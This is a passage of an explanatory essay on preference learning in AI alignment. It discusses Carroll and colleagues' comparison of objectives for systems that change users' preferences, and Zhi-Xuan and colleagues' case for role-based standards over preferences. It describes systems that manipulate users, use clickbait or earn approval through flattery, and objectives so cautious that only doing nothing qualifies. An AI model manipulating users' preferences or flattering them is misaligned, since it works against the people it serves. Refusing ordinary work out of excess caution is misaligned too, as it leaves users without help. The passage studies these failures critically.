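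Always deferring to the person's initial preferences can also fail, though it looks safer. If Bob already believed the conspiracies on the first day, the system would keep him that way, even if he later began to doubt them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he became one. A system that followed his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it, leaving his later self 10 points worse off at every step.

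Making the system consider only the near future doesn't solve the problem either. A short-sighted system won't attempt harmful influence that takes time to work, but it will use clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and erodes the user's trust only later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages influence people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One of the most cautious requires every self the person could become to judge the outcome at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this requirement. They assume that the system already knows all of the person's possible reward functions and how they change, so the difficulty would remain even if preference inference worked perfectly. An objective that favours one "correct" reward function requires someone to say which one is correct. They include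 earlier work by Evans on cognitive biases in this class.

They are still cautiously optimistic, because people with no theory of which wishes count manage to help friends whose wishes change. But a friend has known Tomas for years and doesn't learn how to treat him by maximising his approval.

### Whether preferences are the right object at all

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to search for the right set of preferences. A preference records only that someone ranks one thing above another. If Tomas prefers one condolence letter to another, he may find it more honest, warmer, or just shorter. Which letter he would prefer next time depends on his reason, and the comparison alone doesn't reveal it. In their view, people construct preferences from values such as honesty and health, so a machine must learn those values to act well in new situations.

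They also argue that some options can't be measured on a common scale. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in severe poverty in a democracy and moving to a country that offers security but no political freedom. If people split evenly, a Bradley–Terry model gives the two options equal rewards and predicts that a slightly higher income in the second country would lead a majority to choose it. But a person who is torn between the options may be just as torn after the income rises, and a single number for each option can't represent that.

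They propose instead that machines should follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A general assistant would follow the standard of a good assistant, who respects the user's values without claiming to be certain of them, leaves room for those values to change, and refuses to harm others. They point out that RLHF already works partly like this, because raters of chatbots usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it. On this view, the raters' comparisons are evidence about a standard, though developers have misdescribed them as evidence about preferences.

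The proposal deals well with requests that would harm other people, which a system that only satisfies its user's preferences has no reason to refuse. It also explains why a user's approval of flattery doesn't make flattery good assistance. But raters who miss a dangerous dose when judging which answer they prefer will also miss it when judging which is more helpful. Someone must still choose the raters, write the standard and settle disputes about what it requires. People may easily agree on "respect the user's values" but find it much harder to agree on whether that means bringing Tomas the chicken.

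Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant would still have to learn what each user wants, and they recommend doing this with detailed models of human planning, including the kind that Evans and colleagues began developing. Even a good assistant would order the wrong dinner if it didn't know about Tomas's cholesterol, his brother or the dumplings.
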